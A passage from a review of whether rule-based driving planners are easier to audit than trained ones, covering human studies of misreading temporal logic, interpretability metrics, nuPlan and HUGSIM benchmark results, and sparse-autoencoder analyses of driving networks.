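*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied which parts of formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL) people misread. LTL describes a sequence of states without measured quantities. The project began after two members of the team heard a roboticist explain LTL incorrectly in a talk. Neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew LTL, noticed the mistake.

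The team first collected questions and wrong answers from 90 students, then tested three more groups. The table shows how often people made errors translating a formula into English (reading) and an English sentence into a formula (writing).

| Group | Errors in reading | Errors in writing |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who knew LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

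People's most frequent errors included leaving out "always" and assuming it was there when it wasn't, especially when writing formulas. For example, "red light implies stopped" looks like a rule for the whole journey, but in LTL it applies only to the first moment. To cover the whole journey, the formula needs "always" in front.

The other error was misreading "until". In LTL, "stopped until green" also requires the light to turn green eventually. If the light is broken and stays red forever, a car that waits at it violates the formula, although most English speakers would say the car obeyed. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud made this error.

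Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had produced many errors in the first round, so their figures probably overstate how often people misread ordinary formulas. But even a small error rate matters when there are many rules. If a reader misunderstood 5 percent of formulas and the errors were independent, they would have only about a 28 percent chance of understanding every rule in a catalogue of 25.

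Clearer keywords can reduce such errors. The students' software used "after" to mean "in the next state", which some of them misunderstood. The course replaced it with "next_state", and the later data suggest that this helped. The designer of a DSL for driving could test its vocabulary in the same way before engineers write rules in it.

### Better tools, clearer structure and driving policies

Readers do better when the task is narrower. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people without training in logic used an interface called ASQ-IT to describe behaviour by its start, its end and a constraint in between, which the interface expressed in a form of LTL. Participants did well both at choosing the English description that matched a query and at choosing the query that matched a description, with four options each time. This result doesn't contradict the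 capture-the-flag studies, because choosing the best of four options is much easier than deciding whether a rule has any bad consequence. It suggests that people without training in logic can use temporal logic to ask about a planner's behaviour.

The structure of a rule may also affect how easily people read it. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) compared ordinary LTL formulas with a version that splits a task into levels. The 25 participants, all with a background in science or engineering, read instructions for a robot arm that sorts blocks. They were faster and more accurate with the version split into levels. But the researchers excluded people who scored poorly, judging that they did not understand temporal logic well enough, so the result applies only to readers who already knew the basics.

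Evidence from driving rules is thinner. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes writing dangerous traffic scenarios from an international standard as STL formulas, using the RSS safety distance. The researchers relied on STL Debugger, a program that computes what a formula means and generates examples for its writer to compare with what they intended, and found it useful despite their backgrounds in logic. They were reporting their own experience, not a controlled test, but it fits the other evidence that expertise alone does not prevent errors. Studies that don't provide such tools may also underestimate what an auditor who has them can do.

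Testing the claim that written policies are *easier* to inspect requires comparing them with a neural network. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) made this comparison for motorway driving. Participants received a driving policy as a decision tree, a paragraph of text or a neural network, and had to work out what it would do. The researchers measured accuracy, time and how interpretable people found each version. This design tests prediction directly, but people can work through a network by hand only if it is tiny, so the experiment can't show how a readable tree compares with a 68-million-weight policy that engineers study with specialised software.

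None of these experiments asked professional safety engineers to check a complete driving planner with their usual tools. A study with CW-Net examined what drivers expected a car to do, but it concerned explanations of a trained network.

### When a visible formula hides an error

Most people are unfamiliar with temporal logic, so the difficulty might lie in its notation and not in formal rules as such. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested people on something much simpler, a linear formula that multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. In four experiments, 3,800 people used such a formula to help them estimate the prices of New York apartments.

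Some participants saw the model's formula, and others saw a black box that gave only the predicted price. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. All versions gave the same predictions for the ordinary apartments in the test, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, which supports the claim that short, visible rules help with prediction. But people who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even compared with those who saw a black box. Eight features and their weights were apparently too many for people to use, and a driving planner has many more.

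The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overestimated the price of a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Most surprisingly, participants who could see this number corrected the estimate less than participants shown a black-box model. The team repeated the experiment with prices closer to the US average and got the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude from the last two experiments that the details of the formula had probably distracted people from the apartment itself. When participants wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model, the visible formula no longer made them worse at correcting the error. In the fourth experiment, the formula again did harm, but a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms essentially removed this effect.

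A crash investigator could make a similar mistake by studying the scores in a PDM-Closed trace without noticing the pedestrian at the bus stop. Looking at the scene before the trace, or having software flag unusual scenes, might help. However, the experiments did not involve driving, and their participants were members of the public using a model to estimate prices, not auditors looking for its flaws.

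The most relevant evidence for auditors may be how the researchers designed the misleading apartments. They could read the model's formula, so they knew it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this in the design. They note that such cases would have been harder to find with a black box. The visible formula therefore helped people who were looking for weaknesses, even though it hindered those trying to make a decision.

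### How rarely researchers test readability

Siu and colleagues also checked how often papers that call temporal logic interpretable offer evidence. They searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that made the claim. Three cited social science research in support, and none had tested whether anyone other than the authors could interpret the formulas.

One formula quoted from this literature, which a computer learned from data, requires one of two things. Either z stays below 1.69 throughout time steps 470 to 491 and v_y stays at 3.31 or above throughout steps 473 to 490, or z reaches 1.69 at least once in steps 470 to 491 and y falls below 10.54 at least once in steps 473 to 491. Every symbol has an exact meaning, but a reader can't tell from the formula why 1.69 is the right limit or what is special about step 470.

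The pattern extends beyond temporal logic. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that 128, or 0.7 percent, included a human study. They looked for terms that suggest human involvement, so they may have missed some studies, but even several times as many would be a small share. Siu also co-wrote this paper, so it comes from the same group as the two capture-the-flag studies.

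Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano reached a similar conclusion in *Symbols and Neurons* (2026), a review of 273 studies that use rules, logic or programs to explain or constrain neural networks. They call human-subject studies "scarce", although rule sets and decision trees are still the most common form of explanation. For high-stakes uses, they recommend either user studies or evaluations designed around auditors' needs.

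### Scoring programs without human readers

Human studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers have looked for substitutes. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, score a program by how well a language model can explain it:

1. A language model receives the program and a description of its programming language, and explains the program in plain English.
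2. Another copy checks that the explanation contains no programming jargon, so that it cannot simply pass on the code line by line.
3. A further copy receives only the explanation and the description of the language, and tries to rebuild the program.
4. The researchers compare how the original and the rebuilt program behave. A score of 1 means identical behaviour.

The method tries five times to rebuild each program and counts only the best attempt. The LINT score for a set of programs is the average of these best results.

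Bashir and colleagues tested the score on ordinary C programs and on winning entries from a contest for deliberately unreadable code. They also added useless lines to programs that play a strategy game. Scores fell as the programs became more obscure, which shows that LINT can detect deliberate obfuscation, but the team did not compare the scores with the performance of human readers.

Bashir and colleagues warn that a language model may have more background knowledge than the intended reader, or less if the DSL is unfamiliar. They also advise against training programs to maximise the score, because the explaining model might then pass on the code without making it understandable. Counting the best of five attempts is also generous, since a program can get full marks even if four reconstructions fail.

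Another weakness is that the score depends on behaviour. For example, LangProp's driving program contains a useless rule for slowing near obstacles, which can mislead people who read the program. If an explanation left out this rule, the rebuilt program could still behave identically to the original and score 1.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) use two simpler measures in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They use the time a computer needs to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of working out a single decision by hand, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. These correspond to the two aspects of simulatability that Lipton distinguished.

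The measures would be misleading if one policy ran on fast specialised software and another did not, or if a neural network appeared as a single line of code that calls a library. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" every policy into plain Python, in which each multiplication, addition and comparison appears separately and runs in sequence.

They applied this to small policies that imitate trained networks on simple control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. Decision trees ran faster than neural networks because a computer follows only one branch of a tree. Measured by size, however, a network could do better than a tree with a similar number of parameters. A single measure would also not be enough for ADRD's driving trees, because their depth grew much faster than their number of nodes.

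The number of input values was by far the best predictor of how long a good policy took to run. This is a problem for driving, where a planner may have to consider dozens of objects, each with a position and a speed.

Kohler and colleagues report that their measures broadly agree with earlier user studies, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than equations. But a processor multiplies two long decimals about as easily as it compares two numbers, while a person finds the comparison much easier. The measures also don't account for meaning. Renaming a variable from "gap_to_car_ahead" to "x7" would improve a program's score by making it smaller, but would also make it harder to read. Verma and colleagues' racing program is short and quick to run, so it would score well on both measures, even though its if-statement is easy to misread.

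## How rule-based and trained planners score on driving benchmarks

A planner that is easy to audit can still drive badly. Closed-loop benchmarks are the main evidence on how much driving performance a developer gives up by writing the planner as rules, and on which situations the rules fail to cover. nuPlan is the standard benchmark for planners that work from a list of objects. Rule-based planners had a large lead over trained ones on nuPlan in 2023, but it has since almost disappeared.

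### How nuPlan grades a drive

A nuPlan scenario starts from a recorded street scene and lets the planner drive one car for 15 seconds. Karnchanachari and colleagues grade the drive with a formula much like the one PDM-Closed uses to choose between proposals:

score = (collision × road area × direction × minimum progress) × (5 · time to collision + 5 · progress + 4 · speed limit + 2 · comfort) / 16

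The factors in the first bracket are gates, as in PDM-Closed's rule, with an extra gate for cars that hardly move. The progress term compares the car's progress along the route with the human driver's.

Suppose a car passes all the gates, obeys the speed limit and never gets too close to another vehicle, but it brakes too hard for comfort and covers only 60 percent of the human's distance. It scores (5 + 3 + 4 + 0)/16, or 75 out of 100. If it also causes a crash with another vehicle, it scores 0.

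Each planner gets two closed-loop scores, one with replayed traffic and one with traffic that follows IDM and reacts to the car.

Dauner and colleagues built Val14, a widely used test set with 1,118 scenarios of 14 types. PDM-Closed scored 93 with replayed traffic and 92 with reacting traffic. The best trained planner they tested, PlanCNN, scored 73 and 72. Even plain IDM, by then more than twenty years old, scored higher, at 76 and 77. Researchers had largely missed this because most papers on trained planners compared them only with each other.

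The version of PDM-Closed that beat 24 other teams in the 2023 competition included a neural network, but the network only corrected the later part of the planned trajectory. The simulator's controller uses just the first 2 seconds of the trajectory, so the network had little influence on how the car moved.

### Scores since 2023

Trained planners have nearly caught up with rule-based ones on ordinary driving. The table shows closed-loop scores on Val14 and on Test14-hard, a set of more difficult nuPlan scenarios. Most of the figures come from a compilation by Look. Those for RAD, an extended version of PDM-Closed, come from Ghosh and colleagues, who developed it.

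| Planner | Type | Val14, replayed traffic | Val14, reacting traffic | Test14-hard, replayed traffic | Test14-hard, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| Look's lattice planner | rules | 90.0 | 90.4 | 75.3 | 79.3 |
| RAD | rules | – | 92.3 | – | 80.5 |
| CaRL | trained | 91.3 | 90.6 | – | – |
| Diffusion Planner | trained | 89.9 | 82.8 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
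| Diffusion Planner with refinement | trained, plus rules | 94.3 | 92.9 | 78.9 | 82.0 |
| PLUTO | trained, plus rules | 92.9 | 89.7 | 80.1 | 76.9 |

Look's abstract gives PDM-Closed a score of 76.1 on Test14-hard with reacting traffic, but the paper's table gives 75.2. The lower figure appears above because it matches the 75.19 that Ghosh and colleagues report.

CaRL, the policy that Jaeger and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, comes within 1.5 points of PDM-Closed on Val14, whereas the best trained planner in 2023 was 20 points behind. Diffusion Planner learned from human driving and generates a trajectory by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Alone, it trails PDM-Closed by 9 points in reacting traffic, but when rules refine its output, it beats PDM-Closed in every column. PLUTO also uses rules to score the trajectories its network proposes. Without them,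 its scores in reacting traffic fall to 80.0 on Val14 and 59.7 on Test14-hard, according to Ghosh and colleagues.

This table omits the best trained planners. In April 2026, Le Large and colleagues named GIGAFLOW as the leading one. Wang's DriveZero, published later that year, has an average slightly higher than PDM-Closed's Val14 scores, though it covers a different mix of scenarios. Choosing written rules therefore lowers the score by a point or two at most on ordinary driving in this simulator.

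### Why a few points on nuPlan mean little

PDM-Closed picks its trajectory with nearly the same formula that nuPlan uses to score it, which gives it an advantage it would not have on a real road.

Two experiments suggest that this explains only part of its success. Look's lattice planner chooses trajectories by its own cost terms and still scored 90.0 on Val14. However, it is not independent of the benchmark either, because Look tuned the weights of those terms to raise the nuPlan score on 84 training scenarios. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, gave trained planners the same advantage by having each network generate 15 proposals and using PDM-Closed's scoring rule to choose between them. In reacting traffic, Diffusion Planner reached 91.1 this way, but five other trained generators scored between 40 and 83, so knowing the grading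 formula helps only if at least one proposal is good.

IDM traffic can also favour planners built on IDM, and the scores on Test14-hard support this concern. Diffusion Planner scores 11 points higher than PDM-Closed when the other cars repeat their recorded movements, but 6 points lower when they follow IDM. Replayed traffic probably favours planners that stay close to what the human driver did, because a replayed car keeps going even if the self-driving car is in its way.

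Part of the score also depends on nuPlan's controller, whose errors PDM-Closed can allow for because it simulates them. Ghosh and colleagues found that the Val14 score of their trained planner, LAD, rose from 78.4 to 82.5 when they used a better controller without changing the planner.

Some low scores result from problems in the simulation. Hallgarten and colleagues examined the 51 Val14 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 20 of them, the simulator started the car in an unsafe position or made an object appear right in front of it. In another eight, the simulated traffic behaved unrealistically, for example by running a red light. Scores for the same planner also differ between papers. For PLUTO on Val14 with reacting traffic, Look lists 89.7 and Ghosh and colleagues list 87.0, a larger gap than the one between PDM-Closed and CaRL.

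All of these planners also receive unusually good information about their surroundings. Karnchanachari and colleagues produced nuPlan's object positions by processing the recordings after the drives, so the software could use later measurements to correct earlier ones. They left out night driving and heavy rain because these would have reduced the quality of the position data. PDM-Closed needs a detailed map, which may not be available on a real road.

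### Rare situations

Val14 suits PDM-Closed because a car can complete most of the benchmark's scenarios by staying in its lane. Val14 therefore hardly tests whether rules can cover rare driving situations.

Test14-hard is more demanding, but its designers selected scenarios in which PDM-Closed had done badly. This puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage against any planner with different weaknesses. Many of PDM-Closed's weaknesses were also easy to fix. Replaying the human driver's trajectory scores 86.0 on this set, 10.8 points more than PDM-Closed. RAD's lane changes and replanning halved that gap to 5.4 points, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many "hard" scenarios are hard only for a planner without these abilities.

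Hallgarten and colleagues designed interPlan to test rare situations. They added obstacles, pedestrians or new destinations to nuPlan scenes, with ten scenarios for each of eight types of situation. A car that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores 0. PDM-Closed came first with 42 out of 100, followed by IDM with 31. The highest-scoring trained planners got 25, and UrbanDriver got 4.

PDM-Closed is less capable than even its score of 42 implies. It scored 62 in scenarios that required a lane change without ever reaching the correct lane, because smooth and safe driving earns points even in the wrong lane. It scored 74 at edging around parked vehicles, since it always considers paths 1 metre to either side, but 18 at construction sites, 9 when it had to overtake through the oncoming lane, and 0 at crash sites. It also did worse than IDM with jaywalkers, partly because of its short horizon. Some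 trained planners could leave their lane, but often did so badly. UrbanDriver avoided collisions in only 47 percent of the lane-change scenarios, whereas PDM-Closed avoided them in all.

Engineers have since filled some of these gaps with more rules. In 2025, Distelzweig and colleagues added proposals that lead into other lanes on the route. With 60 proposals instead of 15, the interPlan score rose from 42 to 64, while the Val14 score in reacting traffic fell from 92.3 to 91.6. RAD reached 72 on interPlan. Among the trained planners in the same comparison, LAD scored highest at 40, and Diffusion Planner scored 25.

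LAD contains a small language model that reads an encoded description of the scene and picks a trajectory from a fixed set. If there is time, it first writes a few words about the situation and the intended manoeuvre. Ghosh and colleagues also added LAD's plan to RAD's proposals, and the combined planner, RAD-LAD, scored 74. They see this as evidence that language helps in complicated situations, but the benchmark has 80 scenarios, so a 2-point difference is less than the full score for two of them.

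These results show that engineers can extend a rule-based planner to a new kind of situation once someone has identified it. They are weaker evidence about situations nobody has listed, because interPlan's eight types had been public since 2024. RAD's designers could therefore write rules for blocked lanes, whereas LAD was trained on ordinary nuPlan recordings.

In a larger test, a trained policy scored highest. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested each planner on 1,000 recorded scenes with a lot of interaction between vehicles, such as merges and dense traffic, and another 1,000 chosen at random. They ran the planners against eight kinds of simulated traffic, including IDM, replayed human driving, and trained policies with cautious or aggressive styles.

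In the interactive scenes with IDM traffic, a policy trained by reinforcement learning scored 46.7 and PDM-Closed scored 24.0. In the random scenes, PDM-Closed led 63.7 to 58.8. Both rankings held for all eight kinds of traffic, so the choice of scenes mattered more than the traffic model.

PDM-Closed probably scored low partly because it cannot change lanes. Distelzweig and colleagues gave priority to scenes that require a lane change or a turn, and a planner that does not reach its goal scores 0. Their comparison did not include RAD. In interactive scenes, the trained policy scored 59.5 when the other cars ran the same type of policy it had trained with, but only 38.8 when they replayed human driving. The team concludes that such policies adapt too closely to the opponents used in training.

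### Replacing the planner inside an end-to-end model

In the tests so far, the planners received accurate positions for the objects around them. Look's 2026 experiment tested whether textbook planners still work when a neural network supplies the positions and makes mistakes. Look used UniAD, an end-to-end model from 2023 that detects and tracks objects, maps the road and forecasts how other road users will move. A learned planner inside UniAD normally uses these results to choose a trajectory. Look took the final plan from a textbook planner instead and left the rest of UniAD unchanged.

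Look built sixteen such planners by combining four ways of finding a path with four ways of choosing a trajectory along it. The simplest way of finding a path is to follow the road. Hybrid A\*, a more elaborate method, searches for a way around obstacles using only arcs that a car can steer. To choose the trajectory, the lattice method samples many curves and picks the lowest-cost one without a collision, while the optimisation method adjusts steering and acceleration over the next 3 seconds to minimise a cost function. All sixteen used UniAD's detected objects, forecasts and road outlines, and none had a detailed map.

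The test used HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from 3D reconstructions of real drives. It adds cars that stand still, drive ahead, cross, approach or steer straight at the self-driving car. A collision ends any of the 436 scenarios. The score, from 0 to 100, is the share of the route completed, multiplied by an average grade for safety and comfort.

UniAD's own planner scored 32.0. Nine textbook planners scored higher and seven scored lower. Six of the nine and two of the seven differed from UniAD's planner by more than two standard errors. The best planner, which combined hybrid A\* with optimisation, scored 41.8, and a similar combination scored 41.0, so the top result did not depend on one lucky configuration. Look had not tuned any of the planners for HUGSIM. All sixteen collided less often per step driven than UniAD's planner, but only the best two also completed more of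 the route. The others drove more slowly and completed less of it.

The benefit depended on what the added car was doing:

| Added car | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner | Gain (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 26.6 | 45.4 | +18.8 ± 4.2 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 | +17.8 ± 4.1 |
| Crossing | 22.0 | 37.1 | +15.1 ± 8.0 |
| Same direction | 44.0 | 54.9 | +10.8 ± 3.4 |
| Several types | 21.1 | 30.9 | +9.8 ± 5.4 |
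| None | 59.3 | 67.4 | +8.1 ± 3.0 |
| Steering at the self-driving car | 13.9 | 12.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |

The textbook planner's design explains the largest gains. Hybrid A\* usually treats a standing car as an obstacle and plans a path around it. The textbook planner hit the standing car in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for UniAD's planner. The optimisation step compares the self-driving car's expected position with that of an oncoming car at each moment, so the self-driving car can wait or make room.

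This method fails when the forecast is wrong. UniAD's forecasts do not include another driver steering into the self-driving car, so a planner that relies on them cannot prepare for it. In the textbook planner's worst losses to UniAD's planner, UniAD's planner drove faster and had already passed when the other car arrived, while the textbook planner was still in that car's path.

However, slower driving does not explain the overall gain. The textbook planner does drive more slowly at first (2.2 m/s after one second, compared with 3.5 m/s for UniAD's planner). But it gained only 4.0 points in the scenarios where it was much slower over the first 4 seconds, and 14.6 points where the two planners drove at similar speeds.

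Replacing the planner also helps an auditor identify which part of the system caused a crash. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception network, and Look attributes these crashes to UniAD's planner. In 131 runs, both planners hit a car, so either perception or planning could be responsible. In the remaining 20, the textbook planner avoided the cars but did not finish the route.

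The cause of the 31 crashes is less certain than Look suggests. Once the two planners drive differently, the cameras record different images, so UniAD's perception may have worked from the textbook planner's position and failed from the position where the crash happened. An auditor could check this by comparing the detected objects with the simulator's true positions just before each crash. Running the textbook planners on the true positions, which Look leaves to future work, would also help explain the 131 unresolved cases. Both checks require a model that outputs objects and forecasts, as UniAD does.

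HUGSIM's scoring may also have helped the winner. It doesn't penalize driving in the oncoming lane, which makes it easier to get around a stopped car. nuPlan does penalize this, and there the same planner scored 81.6 on Val14 with replayed traffic, compared with 92.8 for PDM-Closed.

UniAD is also no longer a strong baseline. On the same 436 scenarios, the newer trained model WA-JEPA scored 44.9, ahead of every textbook planner. TerraTransfer++ scored 54.7 and the larger version of DriveZero 48.7, though on other versions of the simulator or other sets of scenarios. Such differences can affect scores, as UniAD's own score ranges from 25.7 to 34.5 across versions. *PlanWAM* (2026) reports that another trained model completed 51.9 percent of the route in hard scenarios and 37.2 percent in extreme ones, but route completion is only one part of the driving score. Textbook planners can therefore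 work with imperfect perception and beat an older trained planner, but the best trained models now drive better in this simulator. Nobody knows yet whether a textbook planner using those models' perception would outperform them.

### Obeying traffic signs

Apart from nuPlan's speed-limit term, neither nuPlan nor HUGSIM grades a planner on obeying traffic signs. In TrafficSignBench, Smirnova and colleagues set up situations where the sign makes a difference, such as when the shortest route uses a road that a sign closes to traffic.

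CaRL had the best conventional driving score of the planners without sign rules but the lowest success rate in the sign tests. The low success rates of these planners are weak evidence of how rule-based and trained planners compare, because none of them had explicit access to the rule it was supposed to follow.

In a second comparison, Smirnova and colleagues added written constraints to every planner, such as hard braking before a stop line, and supplied the constraints with the meaning of each sign. The share of drives in which the car obeyed the sign and reached its destination rose from 7.2 to 76.9 percent for IDM, a one-line formula, and from 2.9 to 80.0 percent for CaRL, a neural network that people can't read. The written rules worked about equally well with both planners, so for this task only the sign rules have to be explicit.

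The fine-tuned version of PlanT-2 succeeded in 72.3 percent of cases and needed no written constraints while driving. But it had learned from 29,462 drives by the planners that used such constraints, so someone still had to write the rules first. In most of its failures, it obeyed the sign but did not reach its destination. This happened in 24.7 percent of the test drives, while it violated a sign in only 3.4 percent.

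Retraining reduced PlanT-2's collision rate from 43.3 to 12.0 percent. Adding the written constraints to the original network reduced it only to 28.5 percent, so obeying signs probably accounts for just part of the improvement from retraining.

To check that the network was responding to the signs, the team repeated 580 drives with the type of each sign removed from the network's input. The success rate fell from 72.8 to 15.4 percent. At one type of crosswalk sign, the car still gave way every time, presumably because the road markings and visible pedestrians were enough. An auditor can learn this much about what a network relies on by changing its inputs, without examining its weights. TrafficSignBench supplies the signs as data, so the results do not show whether a car would recognise them through a camera.

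## Experiments that look inside trained driving policies

Smirnova and colleagues removed traffic signs from PlanT-2's input and found that the network relied on them. But a test like this doesn't show how a network combines a sign with the car's speed and route, or which part of the network an engineer should change. Other researchers have started to examine the activity inside driving networks. Whether written rules are easier to inspect than trained policies depends partly on how much these researchers can find.

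### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a driving network processes a scene, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. One number often responds to several unrelated things, though an auditor would like each to stand for just one, such as a red light. This overlap probably occurs because the network has to store more features than it has numbers. The network can still keep features apart by giving each one its own pattern across the list.

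A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to recover these patterns. Researchers build and use one in six steps:

1. They run the driving network on many scenes, with its weights fixed, and save the activations x from one layer.
2. An encoder multiplies x by a table of weights, which gives one value for each feature.
3. The autoencoder keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, along with any negative ones.
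4. A decoder multiplies each remaining value by its feature's pattern and adds up the results to rebuild the original list.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and decoder until the rebuilt list is close to the original. An extra term in the loss revives features that never become active.
6. The researchers look at the scenes in which a feature is most active and try to give it a name.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are:

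z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc · x, k)), x̂ = W_dec · z

Here z holds the feature values, x̂ is the rebuilt list, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and the autoencoder has learned three patterns: (1, 0) for a red light, (0, 1) for a left turn and (0.7, 0.7) for a pedestrian. The activations (1.4, 1.4) could mean a red light and a left turn, each at strength 1.4, or a pedestrian at strength 2. If k is 1, the autoencoder can use only one pattern, so the result is a pedestrian. The result therefore depends partly on the researchers' choice of k. People also name the patterns themselves, by looking at examples.

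### Route, speed and braking features

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) applied this method to an end-to-end model they built for the purpose. The model takes images from one front camera, the car's motion over the past 4 seconds and a route instruction (straight, left or right). It combines these into a list of 384 numbers, from which it generates 50 proposals. It then predicts how far each proposal is from the path a human would take and selects the one with the smallest predicted distance. PDM-Closed also generates and scores proposals, but its score consists of named terms such as collision and comfort.

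In open-loop tests, the model's trajectories were 1.40 metres from the human path on average, compared with 1.48 to 1.50 metres for three other trained models.

The team grouped features that tend to be active in the same scenes and found four groups of 27 to 64 features each. One group corresponded to left turns, one to right turns, one to driving straight at low speed, and one to driving straight at high speed. When the team assigned each scene to its most active group, the group matched the route instruction in 98.3 percent of scenes, although the autoencoder had never received the instruction as a label.

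This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the autoencoder recovered the route instruction, which is one of the model's inputs. Always guessing "straight" would also have been right most of the time. The accuracy was 99.8 percent for straight driving, 92.9 percent for left turns and 86.4 percent for right turns, which implies that roughly 80 to 90 percent of the scenes were straight.

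Gagvani and colleagues then measured how much the features depend on the camera image. They ran each of 9,000 images with all three route instructions and two different histories of the car's motion. The table shows how much of the variation in the features came from each input.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route instruction alone | 26.1% |
| Past motion alone | 24.0% |
| Route instruction and past motion in combination | 16.9% |
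| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with the other inputs | 18.5% |

Two thirds of the variation does not come from the image. The exact shares depend on the test, since two more similar motion histories would have produced less variation. But the result shows why naming features is risky, because a feature that is active whenever the car brakes for a stop sign may be responding to the sign or, as in the copycat problem, to the car already slowing down.

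To separate these explanations, the team edited only the camera images. In one example, turning a green light red changed a small set of features and switched the plan from driving on to stopping. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the planned path. At least some features therefore respond to what is in the picture.

The researchers also changed features directly, a technique called steering. They increased one feature's value, passed the result back into the network and recorded the new plan. They report predictable, steady changes in sideways movement, curvature and braking.

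An auditor needs to know whether the features that respond to a red light also make the car brake. The evidence that they do is weak. Across edits that added red lights, stop signs or pedestrians, steering a feature had an effect in the expected direction in 61 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one explains only about 3 percent of the variation in the other. If a feature becomes active at a stop sign, an investigator can't conclude that it caused the car to stop.

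A small add-on network that used the features to correct the model's scores reduced the average error of the chosen trajectory by 3.44 percent. But the same network achieved 80 percent of that improvement using the raw activations, which people can't interpret.

### Suppressing faulty features

In PDM-Closed, an auditor can see how each term contributes to a proposal's score. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) tried to recover similar information from GTRS, a trained planner. For each candidate trajectory, GTRS predicts separate scores for properties such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. PDM-Closed calculates the same kinds of scores, but GTRS uses a neural network to estimate them from camera images.

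Motzkus and Bernhard inserted a sparse autoencoder just before the scoring stage, so each trajectory had its own list of features. They named features by examining the scenes where each was most active and tracing its influence back to parts of the image. In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was highly active, but it lowered the score of the chosen trajectory, which went straight. A list of active features would have misrepresented why the planner chose that path.

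To link features to the separate scores, the researchers used gradients to estimate which features mattered, then replaced each promising one with its average value and measured how much every score changed. Features that are active when a car is ahead influenced all the scores, including the one for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard think the network learned that a car close in front often coincides with a junction or a red light. The correlation is real, but a car ahead doesn't determine whether the light is red.

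An auditor could use this finding to choose scenes to test: a red light with no car ahead, and a green light with a stationary car ahead. An engineer could rule out such a dependency in PDM-Closed by reading the code.

The analysis also pointed to one feature, number 177, that harmed several scores. Motzkus and Bernhard set this feature and two closely related ones to zero in every scene, without retraining the network. The table shows some of the results on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. The best possible score is 1.

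| Measure | With autoencoder | Three features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The overall gain is 0.096, but inserting the autoencoder had lowered the score. Compared with the original network, which scored 0.524, the improvement is 0.069, or about 13 percent. The planner also became more cautious, choosing moderate trajectories over risky ones that covered more ground. As in the racing experiments, some of the apparent gain in safety may come from driving more slowly.

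Another result in the same paper makes the gain harder to interpret. Motzkus and Bernhard trained twelve autoencoders with different designs and sizes. Without any suppression, one with 1,024 features raised the overall score from 0.524 to 0.552, and one with 128 features lowered it to 0.418, although it reproduced 98 percent of the variation in the activations. Small errors in rebuilding the activations can therefore change the score by about as much as the deliberate edit did. The paper does not test the effect of suppressing three randomly chosen features, which would have been a helpful comparison. It also does not identify what feature 177 represents, so the harmful influence that the edit removed remains unexplained.

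The second result also matters for tracing. If 2 percent of the variation can change how well a planner drives, the cause of a particular decision may lie in the part the autoencoder leaves out.

Some of the difficulty comes from the planner's design. The traffic-light score is highest when there is no traffic light, so a high score reflects the absence of a violation. Tools that look for strongly active features are poorly suited to finding an absence. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that future networks predict violations instead, which would give these tools something to detect.

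The method was also applied to a second planner, iPad, and removing the rear camera's image did not change iPad's features at all. An auditor would want to know that a camera has no influence on the plan, and could confirm this by blanking the image and comparing trajectories.

Both papers describe their work as the first of its kind, and neither tested its changes in closed-loop driving, where the car's actions affect what it faces next. Nobody has shown that suppressing or steering a feature makes a car safer under those conditions.

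### CW-Net and the car that stopped for a cyclist

Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional developed the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which starts with named features, unlike sparse autoencoders, which find features that people name later. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published the final version in September 2026.

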